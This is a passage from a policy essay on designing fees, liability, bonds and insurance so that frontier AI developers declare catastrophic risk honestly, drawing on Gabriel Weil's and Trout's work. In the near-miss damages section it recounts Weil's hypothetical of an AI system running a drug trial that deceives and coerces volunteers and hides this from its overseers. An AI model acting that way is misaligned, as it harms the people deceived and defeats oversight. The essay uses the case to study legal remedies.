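When this holds at every r, the slope of the expected payment becomes (p − r)L′(r). Liability falls as the declaration rises, so L′(r) is negative. The expected payment therefore falls until r reaches p and rises afterwards, so the developer minimizes it by declaring p.

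Raising a declaration is like making a purchase, in which the developer pays a larger fee for relief from some of its liability. Under the balance condition, the next dollar of relief costs 1 cent when the declared risk is 1%, and 5 cents when it is 5%. A developer that believes the harm has a 5% chance of happening expects each dollar of relief to save it 5 cents, so it keeps raising its declaration until it reaches 5%.

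The scheme is a proper scoring rule that the regulator collects in two instalments. The developer pays the fee F(r) if the year passes without the harm, and the fee plus the liability, F(r) + L(r), if the harm occurs. A regulator can also turn any smooth proper rule into a fee and a liability. It charges the rule's penalty for a year without harm in advance and, if the harm occurs, charges the difference between that penalty and the rule's penalty for a year with harm.

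In the simplest case, the fee is λr and the liability is λ ln(1/r). The fee's slope is λ and the liability's slope is −λ/r, so the condition holds. For small risks, this scheme is almost the same as the logarithmic rule. With λ at $10 billion, each declared percentage point costs $100 million, and halving the declared risk adds about $6.9 billion to the liability.

A quadratic version has a fee of λr² and a liability of 2λ(1 − r). Together they equal the usual squared-error penalty, plus a flat λ if the harm occurs. The table applies both versions to the invented developer's payable incident, which the developer privately thinks has a 5% chance of happening.

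| Declared risk | Fee (logarithmic) | Liability (logarithmic) | Expected total (logarithmic) | Expected total (quadratic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | $69.1 billion | $3.46 billion | $999 million |
| 1% | $100 million | $46.1 billion | $2.40 billion | $991 million |
| 5% | $500 million | $30.0 billion | $2.00 billion | $975 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $23.0 billion | $2.15 billion | $1.00 billion |
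| 20% | $2 billion | $16.1 billion | $2.80 billion | $1.20 billion |

A developer that declares 1% instead of an honest 5% loses about $400 million under the logarithmic version but only $16 million under the quadratic one. The lower declaration also saves it $40 million by avoiding delay and restriction, so lying is profitable under the quadratic version. The lower declaration raises the developer's liability by $16 billion under the logarithmic version, but only from $19 billion to $19.8 billion under the quadratic one.

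### Discounts, refunds and varying damage

The developer gains $10 million for each point it takes off its declaration, which has the same effect as raising the fee by that amount. Under the logarithmic version, the developer would declare about 4.5% instead of 5%. The regulator can cancel this by charging $90 million a point instead of $100 million. Boutilier's compensation payments have the same effect, but a discount on a fee should be easier to get through a legislature than a payment for reporting danger. A small error in estimating the gain does little harm, since the developer would still declare 4.9% if a point were really worth $12 million.

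An honest developer expects to pay $2 billion a year, which the regulator can return as a fixed refund without removing the incentive to reduce the risk. The developer would still save about $310 million a year by cutting the true risk from 5% to 4% and declaring the lower figure. This all assumes the developer could pay $30 billion after an incident.

Because damages vary with the size of the harm, a regulator can ask for an amount of money instead of a probability. The developer would declare the damage it expects to cause in a year, M, and pay M as its fee. If an incident occurred, it would owe the actual damage multiplied by ln(λ/M), on top of ordinary compensation. A developer that sees a 5% chance of a $20 billion incident expects $1 billion of damage, and declaring that amount minimizes its expected bill. With λ at $10 billion, its multiplier would be about 2.3. Declaring only $500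 million would raise the multiplier to about 3 and the expected bill by almost $200 million.

This partly answers an objection from Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. The regulator doesn't have to measure the risk, because the developer chooses its own tax. But a developer that sincerely underrates the risk would pay too little at the start, and might learn of its mistake only through a disaster.

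There may be no published AI proposal of exactly this form. The closest is probably *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), which proposes a government insurance programme with fees based on a survey of experts. Developers would pay more if the surveyed risk was higher, but a developer that gave a low answer would not face greater liability later.

### Declaring the value of a house

Tax collectors have long faced the same problem with property. Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, proposed letting landowners declare the value of their own land and letting the state tax or buy the land at that value. The economist Arnold Harberger later suggested letting anyone buy at the declared price. An owner who declares a low value saves tax but may have to sell for less than the property is worth.

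This keeps owners honest only if the tax rate matches the chance of a sale. If the tax is 1% a year, an owner who declares a dollar more pays one cent more in tax and receives a dollar more if someone buys. She gains by declaring too much if she thinks the chance of a sale is 5%, and by declaring too little if she thinks it is 0.1% because the state almost never buys. A developer would make the same calculation about a large liability that courts rarely enforced.

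Insurers punish understatement differently. If an owner insures a $400,000 house for $200,000 and then has a $100,000 fire, many policies pay only $50,000, because the owner paid half the proper premium. To apply this rule, the insurer needs to know what the house was worth, which a surveyor can usually work out even after a fire.

### Liability for the declaration or for the gap

A regulator could copy the insurers by having a court or an insurer estimate, after an incident, how likely the harm had been. The developer would then pay according to how far that estimate exceeded the probability it had declared. The formulas above instead base liability on the declaration alone, so nobody has to decide what the true probability was.

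The gap version is appealing because a developer that honestly declared 5% owes nothing extra if the court agrees with that estimate. Under declaration-keyed liability, the same developer would owe $30 billion after an incident, which many people would find unfair.

But there is no surveyor for the risk of an AI disaster. If the developer believes the risk is 5% and expects a court to settle on 2%, it can declare 2% and owe no extra liability. It is then forecasting the court's opinion, and the regulator learns little more than it could by asking the court's experts. Courts may also overestimate how likely a disaster was because it has just happened. A developer that expected this would declare too high a risk.

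Using a benchmark can also penalize a company for investigating its risks. A court would probably rely on the developer's own records, which would not include results from tests it never ran. Suppose the invented developer is considering a safety test that has a one in ten chance of raising its risk estimate from 5% to 32% and would otherwise lower it to 2%. Without the test, plaintiffs could prove a risk of no more than 2%, so the developer can safely declare 2%. If it runs the test, it must declare 32% in one case out of ten and 2% in the rest, or 5% on average. The extra three percentage points cost it $30 million on average, in addition to the cost of the test.

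Under the declaration-keyed scheme, the same test would save the developer about $430 million on average, because the developer could match its declaration to the result. This is a strong reason to prefer that scheme, even though it seems less fair.

A developer may also discover a danger after it has filed. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell studied how governments should treat people who report their own violations. If an offender has a one in ten chance of paying a $1,000 fine, a government can charge anyone who confesses $100 instead. The deterrent stays the same, and the government spends less on finding offenders.

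The regulator could similarly let a developer correct a declaration by paying the difference in fees. Suppose a developer declares 5% and soon learns that the risk is 20%. Raising its declaration adds $1.5 billion in fees but cuts its expected liability by about $2.8 billion, so the developer gains about $1.3 billion. If the regulator also fined it more than that for the earlier figure, the developer would do better not to report the change.

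### Damages for near misses

If a catastrophe would cause more damage than the developer could pay for, the regulator could collect the fee but never the liability, so the developer would declare zero risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the liability after a smaller harm instead. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system did limited harm but could have done far more.

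His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he imagines a court finding that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

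Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's decision to train or deploy the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk, and EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries. If precautions that halved the chance of an injury would also have halved the catastrophic risk, the measure is 1. If they would have cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, the measure is 0.2, and the plaintiff's award is correspondingly smaller. This stops developers from reducing what they owe by preventing only the small harms.

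The size of the award depends on whether CT is the harm expected in advance or the harm the system actually did, and Weil's post describes it both ways. If the trial had only a one in ten chance of injuring anyone, a $2 billion award after the injuries would make the developer expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Using the expected harm would correct this by lowering CT from $10 million to $1 million, which would raise the total award to $20 billion. Using the actual harm would leave the award at $2 billion.

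N is a benchmark, so it raises the same worry that companies will avoid investigating. Weil would base N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known at the time. A court could then hold a developer responsible for skipping a standard safety test, but it would have much more trouble doing so for a new kind of test that nobody had run, since nobody could say what it would have found.

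American law may also put too low a value on N. In most states, relatives can sue for what they lost through a death, but nobody can sue for the value that life had to the person who died. Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that this rule, applied strictly, would value a quick and painless extinction at zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far, but he still wants legislatures to change the rule.

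### The case against near-miss damages

Trout argues that the proposal is legally unprecedented, that near misses connected with catastrophic risk may be hard to find, that courts will estimate that risk badly, and that developers may respond by spending more on lawyers than on safety. Weil doesn't seem to have answered Trout by name, but he has discussed most of these problems in his articles and interviews.

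The legal problem is serious, and Weil mostly agrees. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove after most AI accidents. The US Constitution's due process guarantee also limits the size of awards, which the Supreme Court settled in *BMW v. Gore* in 1996, according to *Constitutional Tort Reform*.

The US Supreme Court was sceptical of an argument like Weil's in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). A Utah court had approved $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. According to *The Conservative Split on Punitive Damages* (2003), the Utah court relied on testimony that the insurer's misconduct would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award and said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times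 the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court also barred juries from punishing a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and a catastrophic risk falls almost entirely on such people.

Weil therefore puts more hope in legislation. A statute could remove the requirement of malice and warn developers about the awards in advance, which might meet part of the constitutional objection. But he told Filan that legislatures almost never pass laws that make it easier to sue. One attempt is a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. It would declare the development of frontier AI models abnormally dangerous, so developers would owe damages for catastrophic harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Such a law could make it easier to win compensation after an incident small enough for the damages to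 be paid, but it could not by itself make a developer pay for a catastrophe that left nobody alive to sue.

Weil also accepts that his plan depends on near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he writes that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that loss, and governments may need to approve models before release instead. The near misses don't have to happen, as long as developers expect to pay for them if they do.

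The award this requires may exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose a court values the invented developer's unpayable catastrophe at $1 trillion. A 1% chance of it then amounts to $10 billion of expected harm. If the only near miss is the precursor event, with a probability of 20%, the award after a precursor would have to be $50 billion for the developer to expect to pay $10 billion. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. If the developer could pay no more than that, it would expect to pay only $2 billion, a fifth of the proper charge.

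Developers might also get rid of the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. In the comments on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that this is a danger and says it is why his formula gives so much weight to the link between the small harm and the large risk. But the strength of that link is one of the hardest things for a court to estimate.

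He is less worried about errors in those estimates. He argues that a jury needs to be right only on average, because developers respond to the award they expect. A jury would also know how the system had failed, whereas a regulator writing rules in advance would not. And every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states it.

These are good replies, but errors cancel out only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose a developer is equally likely to face an award of zero or $40 billion. The average award is $20 billion, but a developer with only $20 billion would pay $10 billion on average. Even if developers could pay in full, the errors may not cancel out, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to correct any bias the experts share.

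A fixed formula would leave juries less to decide. Robin Hanson, who proposed the refuge tickets, has suggested increasing the damages for each item the accident meets on a checklist of dangerous features. Weil finds this arbitrary, because it gives every item equal weight and many are matters of degree. He would still welcome a better formula written into law, if someone could find one with inputs that are easy to estimate.

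Trout's point about lawyers seems the hardest to answer. A developer that persuades a jury to halve N saves as much as one that halves the risk, and persuading the jury may be cheaper. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, so that a cautious insurer examines their safety work before anything goes wrong. This should help, but the insurer would also benefit from a good legal team.

### The wrong probability

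Weil's proposal charges developers for catastrophic risk but doesn't require them to declare it. If a regulator also required declarations, an honest one could cost the developer money, because plaintiffs would use a high figure as evidence for a larger N. The developer would again have a reason to declare a low figure.

Increasing the near-miss award when the declared risk of catastrophe was low would not fix this, because the developer would weigh the fee against the probability of paying the award, which is the probability of a near miss. With a fee of λr and an award of λ ln(1/r) after a near miss, the hypothetical developer would do best to declare 20%, its estimate for the near miss, whether it thought the chance of an unpayable catastrophe was 1% or 10%.

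## Making sure the penalty can be collected

Under the fee-and-liability scheme, a developer that honestly declares a 5% risk owes $30 billion after an incident, while one that declares 0.1% owes $69 billion. A company with only $20 billion loses all of it either way, so the larger liability gives it no reason to declare 5%.

Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such people take on too many risky activities and take too little care over them. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives an example in which a precaution costing 2.49 cuts the chance of an accident from 15% to 10%. The accident does 100 of harm, so the precaution is worth taking because it prevents 5 of expected harm. A person with assets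 of 50 takes it because it cuts their expected liability by 2.50, but a person with assets of 20 doesn't because it cuts theirs by only 1.

The problem is milder when the law holds people liable only for carelessness, because they can then avoid liability by taking proper care. The fee-and-liability scheme charges a developer no matter how careful it was, so the problem applies in full.

Victims usually can't collect from a company's owners, because shareholders with limited liability can lose only what they invested. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the state grants this privilege on the premise that someone will insure, regulate or compensate the harm a company does, and that this premise fails for a catastrophe nobody can pay for. The article called for Congress to delay Anthropic's share sale until a law required insurance and compensation funds. The sale went ahead in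 November 2026.

### How much the developer must have to lose

Let A be the most that the liability could take from the developer after an incident. With a fee of λr and a liability of λ ln(1/r), an honest developer expects to pay λp + pλ ln(1/p). A developer that declares zero pays no fee and owes an infinite sum after an incident, but it loses only A, so it expects to pay pA. Honesty is therefore cheaper only if

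A > λ(1 + ln(1/p)).

With λ at $10 billion, A must exceed about $40 billion if the developer's private estimate is 5%, and about $56 billion if it is 1%. The first figure is $10 billion more than the honest developer's liability because declaring zero also saves the $500 million fee for certain, which is worth as much as avoiding a 5% chance of paying $10 billion.

The table shows the expected costs for the hypothetical developer's payable incident. It assumes that the regulator has already discounted the fee to cancel the $10 million the developer gains from each point of understatement.

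| Assets the liability can reach | Expected cost of declaring 5% | Expected cost of declaring zero |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $30 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $40 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| $60 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |

A developer with $20 billion would have to declare a risk of at least 13.5% to reduce what it would lose after an incident. If it declared a risk above zero but below 13.5%, it would pay a fee without reducing that loss. It would do best to declare zero unless its private estimate was above about 37%.

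The condition is hardest to meet for small risks. A developer with $50 billion to lose would honestly report a private estimate of 5%, but would report zero if its estimate were 1%. If a catastrophe would make it impossible to pay the penalty, the amount that can be collected, A, is zero, however rich the company is.

The regulator could lower λ instead. If λ were $4 billion, a developer with a private estimate of 5% would need only $16 billion to lose for the penalty to deter it from declaring zero, so the developer with $20 billion would stop doing so. But a weaker penalty also lets a developer understate its estimate more. Without the discount on the fee, this developer would declare 4%, compared with 4.5% if λ were $10 billion. If each percentage point off its declaration were worth $90 million to it, about one day of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026, it would go back to declaring zero.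 A developer with the same $20 billion but a private estimate of 1% would declare zero either way, unless λ fell to about $3.5 billion.

The quadratic version needs less money because its liability never exceeds 2λ. At a weight of $10 billion, $19.5 billion would be enough for a 5% estimate. But at that weight, the gain of $10 million a point would still lead the developer to declare zero risk, unless the regulator cancelled that gain.

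### What developers could pay in late 2026

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many smaller private developers probably could not. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if their investors stayed calm.

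His figures for Anthropic, a valuation of about $60 billion and yearly revenue of about $2 billion, are far out of date. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the company sold shares in November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, the company's value rose to around $2 trillion on the first day of trading, and it raised about $79.4 billion from the sale.

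Before the sale, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to the prospectus as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a lower total of $122 billion. With the proceeds of the sale, Anthropic probably has around $200 billion, enough to meet the $56 billion condition and ten times what Trout's test requires.

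A court could not collect the company's $2 trillion market value, because that is the value of shares that belong to other people. The company could sell new shares to pay a judgment, but only at the price investors would give after the incident. Market value still gives the owners a reason to want an honest declaration, because a liability large enough to bankrupt the company would cost them whatever their shares were still worth. Only the value left after the incident counts, since the owners would lose the rest whatever the company had declared. If an incident wiped out 95% of the $2 trillion, they would still have $100 billion to lose. If it ended the business, having declared zero would cost them nothing more.

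In a collapse, victims would also compete with suppliers for the cash. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing power, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Other totals differ because of what they include. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion from an earlier draft of the prospectus. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times count of up to $807 billion, but some of those agreements are conditional.

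Suppose Anthropic failed with $200 billion in assets and owed victims $40 billion. If its suppliers claimed the full $441 billion in commitments that it can't cancel, and every creditor were paid the same fraction of its claim, the victims would receive about $17 billion. Suppliers could resell the computing power and claim less, which would leave more for the victims, but lenders with collateral would be paid first, which could leave them less.

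Anthropic's cash may not last either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is available, more than twice Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue. Revenue has grown since then, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time. OpenAI has filed its prospectus confidentially and doesn't plan to list this year, so outsiders know less about what it could pay.

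Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. The race for market share seems to him at least as important. He may well be right about how these companies develop AI, but a penalty too small to change that could still change what they report about their models, because changing a reported number is much easier than slowing down a research programme.

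### Posted bonds

A regulator can require a developer to post a bond, so that collecting the penalty doesn't depend on the developer's future finances. A bond is money or a guarantee that the developer provides in advance and forfeits if a stated event occurs. The simplest approach is to set the bond equal to the liability that goes with the developer's declaration. The hypothetical developer would then post $30 billion if it declared 5%, $46 billion if it declared 1%, and $69 billion if it declared 0.1%.

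This prevents a developer from declaring a risk so low that it could not pay the penalty. For example, a developer that could raise only $20 billion would have to declare at least 13.5%. But it also prevents some developers from telling the truth. If that developer believed the risk was 1%, it would still have to declare 13.5%, and its fee would be $1.35 billion instead of $100 million. A start-up with $1 billion would have to declare about 90% and owe a fee of $9 billion, so it could not operate. The regulator could reduce this problem by setting a lower λ for developers whose models can do less damage.

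Tying up money also distorts the reports of companies that can afford it. Suppose each dollar in the bond costs the developer k dollars a year more than the interest it earns. The developer now minimizes

λr + (p + k)λ ln(1/r),

and its best declaration is r = p + k. If k is 1%, a developer with a private estimate of 5% declares 6%, and one with a private estimate of 1% declares 2%. The regulator could subtract k from every declaration, but it would have to know what each company pays for capital.

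Slow settlement makes this worse. If the regulator waited a year after each deadline to allow for late discoveries, developers would have two years' bonds posted at once, and the developer whose private estimate is 5% would declare 7%.

An independent trustee should hold the money in government bonds or something equally safe. The developer's own shares would be poor security, because they would lose their value in the same incident that the money was meant to cover. The regulator should not keep forfeited money for its own budget, since it would then gain by ruling that an incident had happened.

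A developer might instead pay a surety, a company that promises to pay the regulator and then recovers the money from the developer. This ties up less capital, although a surety may demand collateral if it doubts the developer will repay it. Trout's $20 billion limit for insurance suggests that a surety bond of $30 billion would be hard to find.

### Bonds in mining and oil

The United States has long required bonds from mining and drilling companies, but many of the bonds have been too small. Since 1977, coal companies have had to post a bond before mining, which they get back once they have restored the land. Regulators let some companies that seemed too financially strong to fail "self-bond", which meant they only had to promise to pay. Three of the largest, Alpha, Arch and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. Arch and Peabody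 later replaced theirs with outside security.

The operator of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992 and left behind water contaminated with cyanide and metals. The state held a bond of less than $10 million, but the clean-up has cost more than $150 million.

The gaps in oil are larger. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that the government held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds for offshore wells and platforms that would cost between $40 billion and $70 billion to remove. Part of this gap was deliberate, because officials excused financially strong companies from posting bonds and could pursue former owners for the money.

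On land, the same office found in 2019 that 84% of the federal bonds it could match to wells were probably too small to restore the sites, even at the low end of its cost estimates. The minimum bond amounts were set in 1951 and 1960, and the government didn't raise them until 2024. A bond for AI developers could become too small much faster, since the damage their models can do may grow every year.

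Mine bonds cover a cost that is almost certain to arise and that engineers can estimate. Rules for accidents have fallen even further short of the actual costs. Offshore operators in the United States must show they could pay for an oil spill, but only up to $150 million. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 cost BP more than $60 billion, which it could pay only because it was a very large company. A bond against an AI incident would be more like the rules for spills than those for mines.

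The economist James Boyd, in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001), supports bonding rules but criticises how governments apply them. He objects especially to letting companies qualify by showing healthy accounts, as the coal companies did, because a healthy company can fail before its obligations fall due. An AI regulator that excused a developer from posting a bond because of its market value would make the same mistake.

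In *Limits to environmental bonds* (1993), Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy are more doubtful about bonds themselves and identify three obstacles: a regulator may wrongly keep the money, companies may be unable to raise it, and the law may restrict contracts that impose large penalties. They think bonds work best when few parties are involved, the damage is well understood, the end date is fixed and the sum is fairly small. A bond on a precursor event such as a break-in could meet most of these conditions, but a bond of tens of billions of dollars against a payable incident would meet very few.

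### Parent guarantees and minimum assets

A large company could keep its riskiest models in a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but victims can't count on it. A regulator could instead require the parent to sign a guarantee before the subsidiary trains or releases a model. Shavell's 1986 paper suggests that extending liability this way reduces risk if the parent has assets at stake and can control the subsidiary.

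A guarantee doesn't require setting money aside, but its value depends on whether the company that signs it can pay. Shavell also cites Boyd and Daniel Ingberman, who argue that companies exposed to someone else's liability may reduce their own capital to limit their losses. An independent developer has no parent company to sign a guarantee. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, but limited liability protects them as it does any other shareholder.

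A minimum asset rule would let a developer operate only if it had at least a certain amount of assets. Shavell's 2005 paper proves, for a simple model, that the best minimum is always lower than the harm a company could do. In one of its examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing 100 of harm. Some people gain 5 from it, less than the expected harm of 10, and others gain 15. A minimum of 50 is enough to discourage the first group, because their expected liability is then at least 5, as much as they gain. Raising the minimum to 100 would only shut out more of the people who gain 15.

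In Shavell's model, people with slightly fewer assets take slightly less care, but under the fee-and-liability scheme a small difference in assets can decide whether a developer reports honestly at all. A developer that privately estimates the risk at 5% declares 5% if it has a little more than $40 billion to lose, and zero if it has a little less. The regulator would also have to set the minimum assets according to the smallest risk it wanted reported, at about $79 billion for a private estimate of 0.1%.

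Shavell notes that companies can raise capital to meet a minimum asset requirement, which makes a high minimum less harmful, but that they can sometimes shield assets from liability. The regulator would therefore have to subtract debts and non-cancellable contracts from a company's assets, and keep checking them. Such rules are more useful when strangers bear the harm, as they would in many AI disasters, than when a company mainly endangers its own customers, who can demand a lower price or go elsewhere.

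### Making rivals pay the shortfall

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe it can't fully pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. American states similarly make other insurers contribute to a failed insurer's customers' claims. There is also a precedent in offshore oil. When Fieldwood Energy went bankrupt in 2020, Apache, a former owner of many of its wells, had to take on much of the cost of removing them.

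Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. The share should not depend on the risk the developer declares, because declaring a higher risk would then make it pay a larger share for its rivals' accidents, giving it another reason to understate its risk.

Friedman expects developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, with an exemption from competition law if necessary. They might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do. Mutual insurance would give them a reason to warn a rival about a shared weakness, which pooled refunds would not.

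The proposal does more to secure compensation than to encourage honest reporting. Suppose the invented developer has $20 billion and four equally risky rivals, and the lowest permitted declaration is 0.1%. If it declares 0.1% and an incident happens, it loses its $20 billion and the rivals pay the remaining $49 billion. If it declares 5%, the rivals pay only $10 billion, but it still loses its $20 billion. The developer therefore still does best by declaring as little as possible.

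The developer's rivals, however, now have a strong interest in what it declares. If the risk really is 5%, declaring the low figure costs each of them almost $490 million a year on average, or nearly $2 billion altogether. The developer saves only about $490 million in fees, so the rivals could pay those fees for it and still come out ahead. But they would push the declaration towards their own estimate of the risk, and they may know little about models that a competitor keeps secret.

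Friedman guards against recklessness mainly by having rivals pay only after the responsible developer has used up all its assets. He also considers having them pay sooner, for example above a fixed sum, because bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or hand the company's technology and staff to someone less careful. The rivals' contribution might then be a loan that the developer had to repay. Unless the developer actually repaid it, having rivals pay sooner would weaken the incentive to report honestly, because the developer would lose less after a low declaration.

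Shared liability would also be weakest when one flaw affected every developer's models, because all the developers might need rescuing at once. Some disasters would cost more than even the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, several times the combined net assets of the four large companies that Trout considered safe.

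## Requiring insurance and reading the premium as a second estimate

If the law requires developers to carry insurance, an insurer has to put a price on the risk, and a regulator can compare that price with the developer's declaration. An insurer, like a rival that has to cover a developer's unpaid damages, has a financial reason to find out the real risk. A rival can seldom see inside the company, but an insurer can refuse to sell a policy until the developer lets it inspect.

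The premium is informative because an insurer loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the customer if it charges too much. Unlike the developer, the insurer has no release that a high risk estimate could delay, and its share price doesn't depend on the model looking safe.

### From a premium to a probability

The basic relation is

premium = expected insured loss × (1 + loading),

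where the loading, written here as a fraction of the expected loss, covers the insurer's costs, its profit and its reward for bearing uncertainty. Suppose the invented developer buys $1 billion of cover against its payable incident, and the insurer agrees that the chance is 5%. The expected insured loss is $50 million, and with a loading of 100% the premium is $100 million. A regulator who knows the loading can work backwards to 5%.

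Trout reports that insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60% of their premiums in claims, which corresponds to a loading of 67% to 150%. A $100 million premium would then mean that the insurer estimates the risk at 4% to 6%. That range is narrow enough to cast doubt on a developer's declared risk of 0.1%.

The premium does not reflect how far a loss would exceed the policy limit. An insurer that owes at most $1 billion charges the same whether the incident would cost $10 billion or $1 trillion, as long as the probability is the same. For losses within the limit, the regulator cannot tell from the premium alone how likely or how large a claim is, because an expected loss of $50 million could mean a 5% chance of a $1 billion claim or a 50% chance of a $100 million one.

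Large companies usually buy cover in layers, which helps with the second problem. Suppose the first $100 million of cover costs $40 million and the last $100 million, which pays only on losses above $900 million, costs $10 million. With a loading of 100%, the insurers estimate roughly a 20% chance of a loss that reaches the first layer and a 5% chance of one that reaches the last. Prices for ten such layers would show how the probability falls as the damage grows, but only up to $1 billion.

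Premiums are harder to read as risk estimates when the event is rare. With only a few frontier developers to insure, an insurer can't rely on premiums from hundreds of policies without claims to pay for one large claim, so it has to keep most of the policy limit available. Suppose this costs the insurer five cents a year for each dollar of cover, and that the premium is the expected loss plus this cost.

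| Insurer's estimate | Expected loss on $1 billion of cover | Cost of capital | Premium | Risk a regulator would infer, assuming a 100% loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million | 5% |
| 1% | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million | 3% |
| 0.1% | $1 million | $50 million | $51 million | 2.6% |

The insurer believes the last two risks differ by a factor of ten, but their premiums differ by only 15%, because a premium for a small probability is mostly the price of capital.

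This makes the few existing prices hard to interpret. Insurers told Trout that they might provide up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for a frontier developer's catastrophic risks, at about 6 to 10% of the limit. Ordinary cyber cover costs between 0.05% and 0.5%. Allowing for the usual loadings, the AI prices imply a yearly risk of about 2 to 6%. But these prices come from conversations rather than signed policies, and insurers charge more for any risk they don't understand, so the prices may reflect insurers' uncertainty as much as a belief that the risk is high.

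A premium also depends on what courts will make the developer pay. If victims could prove carelessness after only half of all incidents, the insurer would halve the premium, and the regulator would read a 5% risk as 2.5%. Weil and Arnold warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. The premium reflects risk most accurately under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm however careful it was.

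### Insurers in place of hired certifiers

Several American proposals would rely on private auditors instead. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives since July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organisations". Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five of them. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors, as banks did with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, so strict auditors would lose business to lenient ones.

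The usual reply is that Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical goods, has done honest work for more than a century while manufacturers paid for its tests. Weil points out that fire insurers backed it from the start, in 1894, because they lost money when buildings burned. He thinks manufacturers can pay for the tests today because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might burn. A rogue AI model, however, may attack a company that never bought anything from its developer.

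Weil would therefore have an insurer do the certifier's job. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and neither task requires it to judge an AI model. Each policy would last a year and cover the developer's whole operation. The insurer would reassess the price if the developer started a new frontier training run, released a model's weights (the files needed to run it) or found capabilities beyond those it had already tested.

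He accepts that the premium reflects an honest estimate of the risk only where the insurer's own capital is at stake. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more to lose from it than a hired auditor. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and to be liable for false ones. Those assessments could give a regulator a more useful second estimate than the premium, because they should show the expected loss separately from the cost of capital.

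Trout has designed a narrower mandate. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, would probably gain from a larger market, but he says that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not pay for it.

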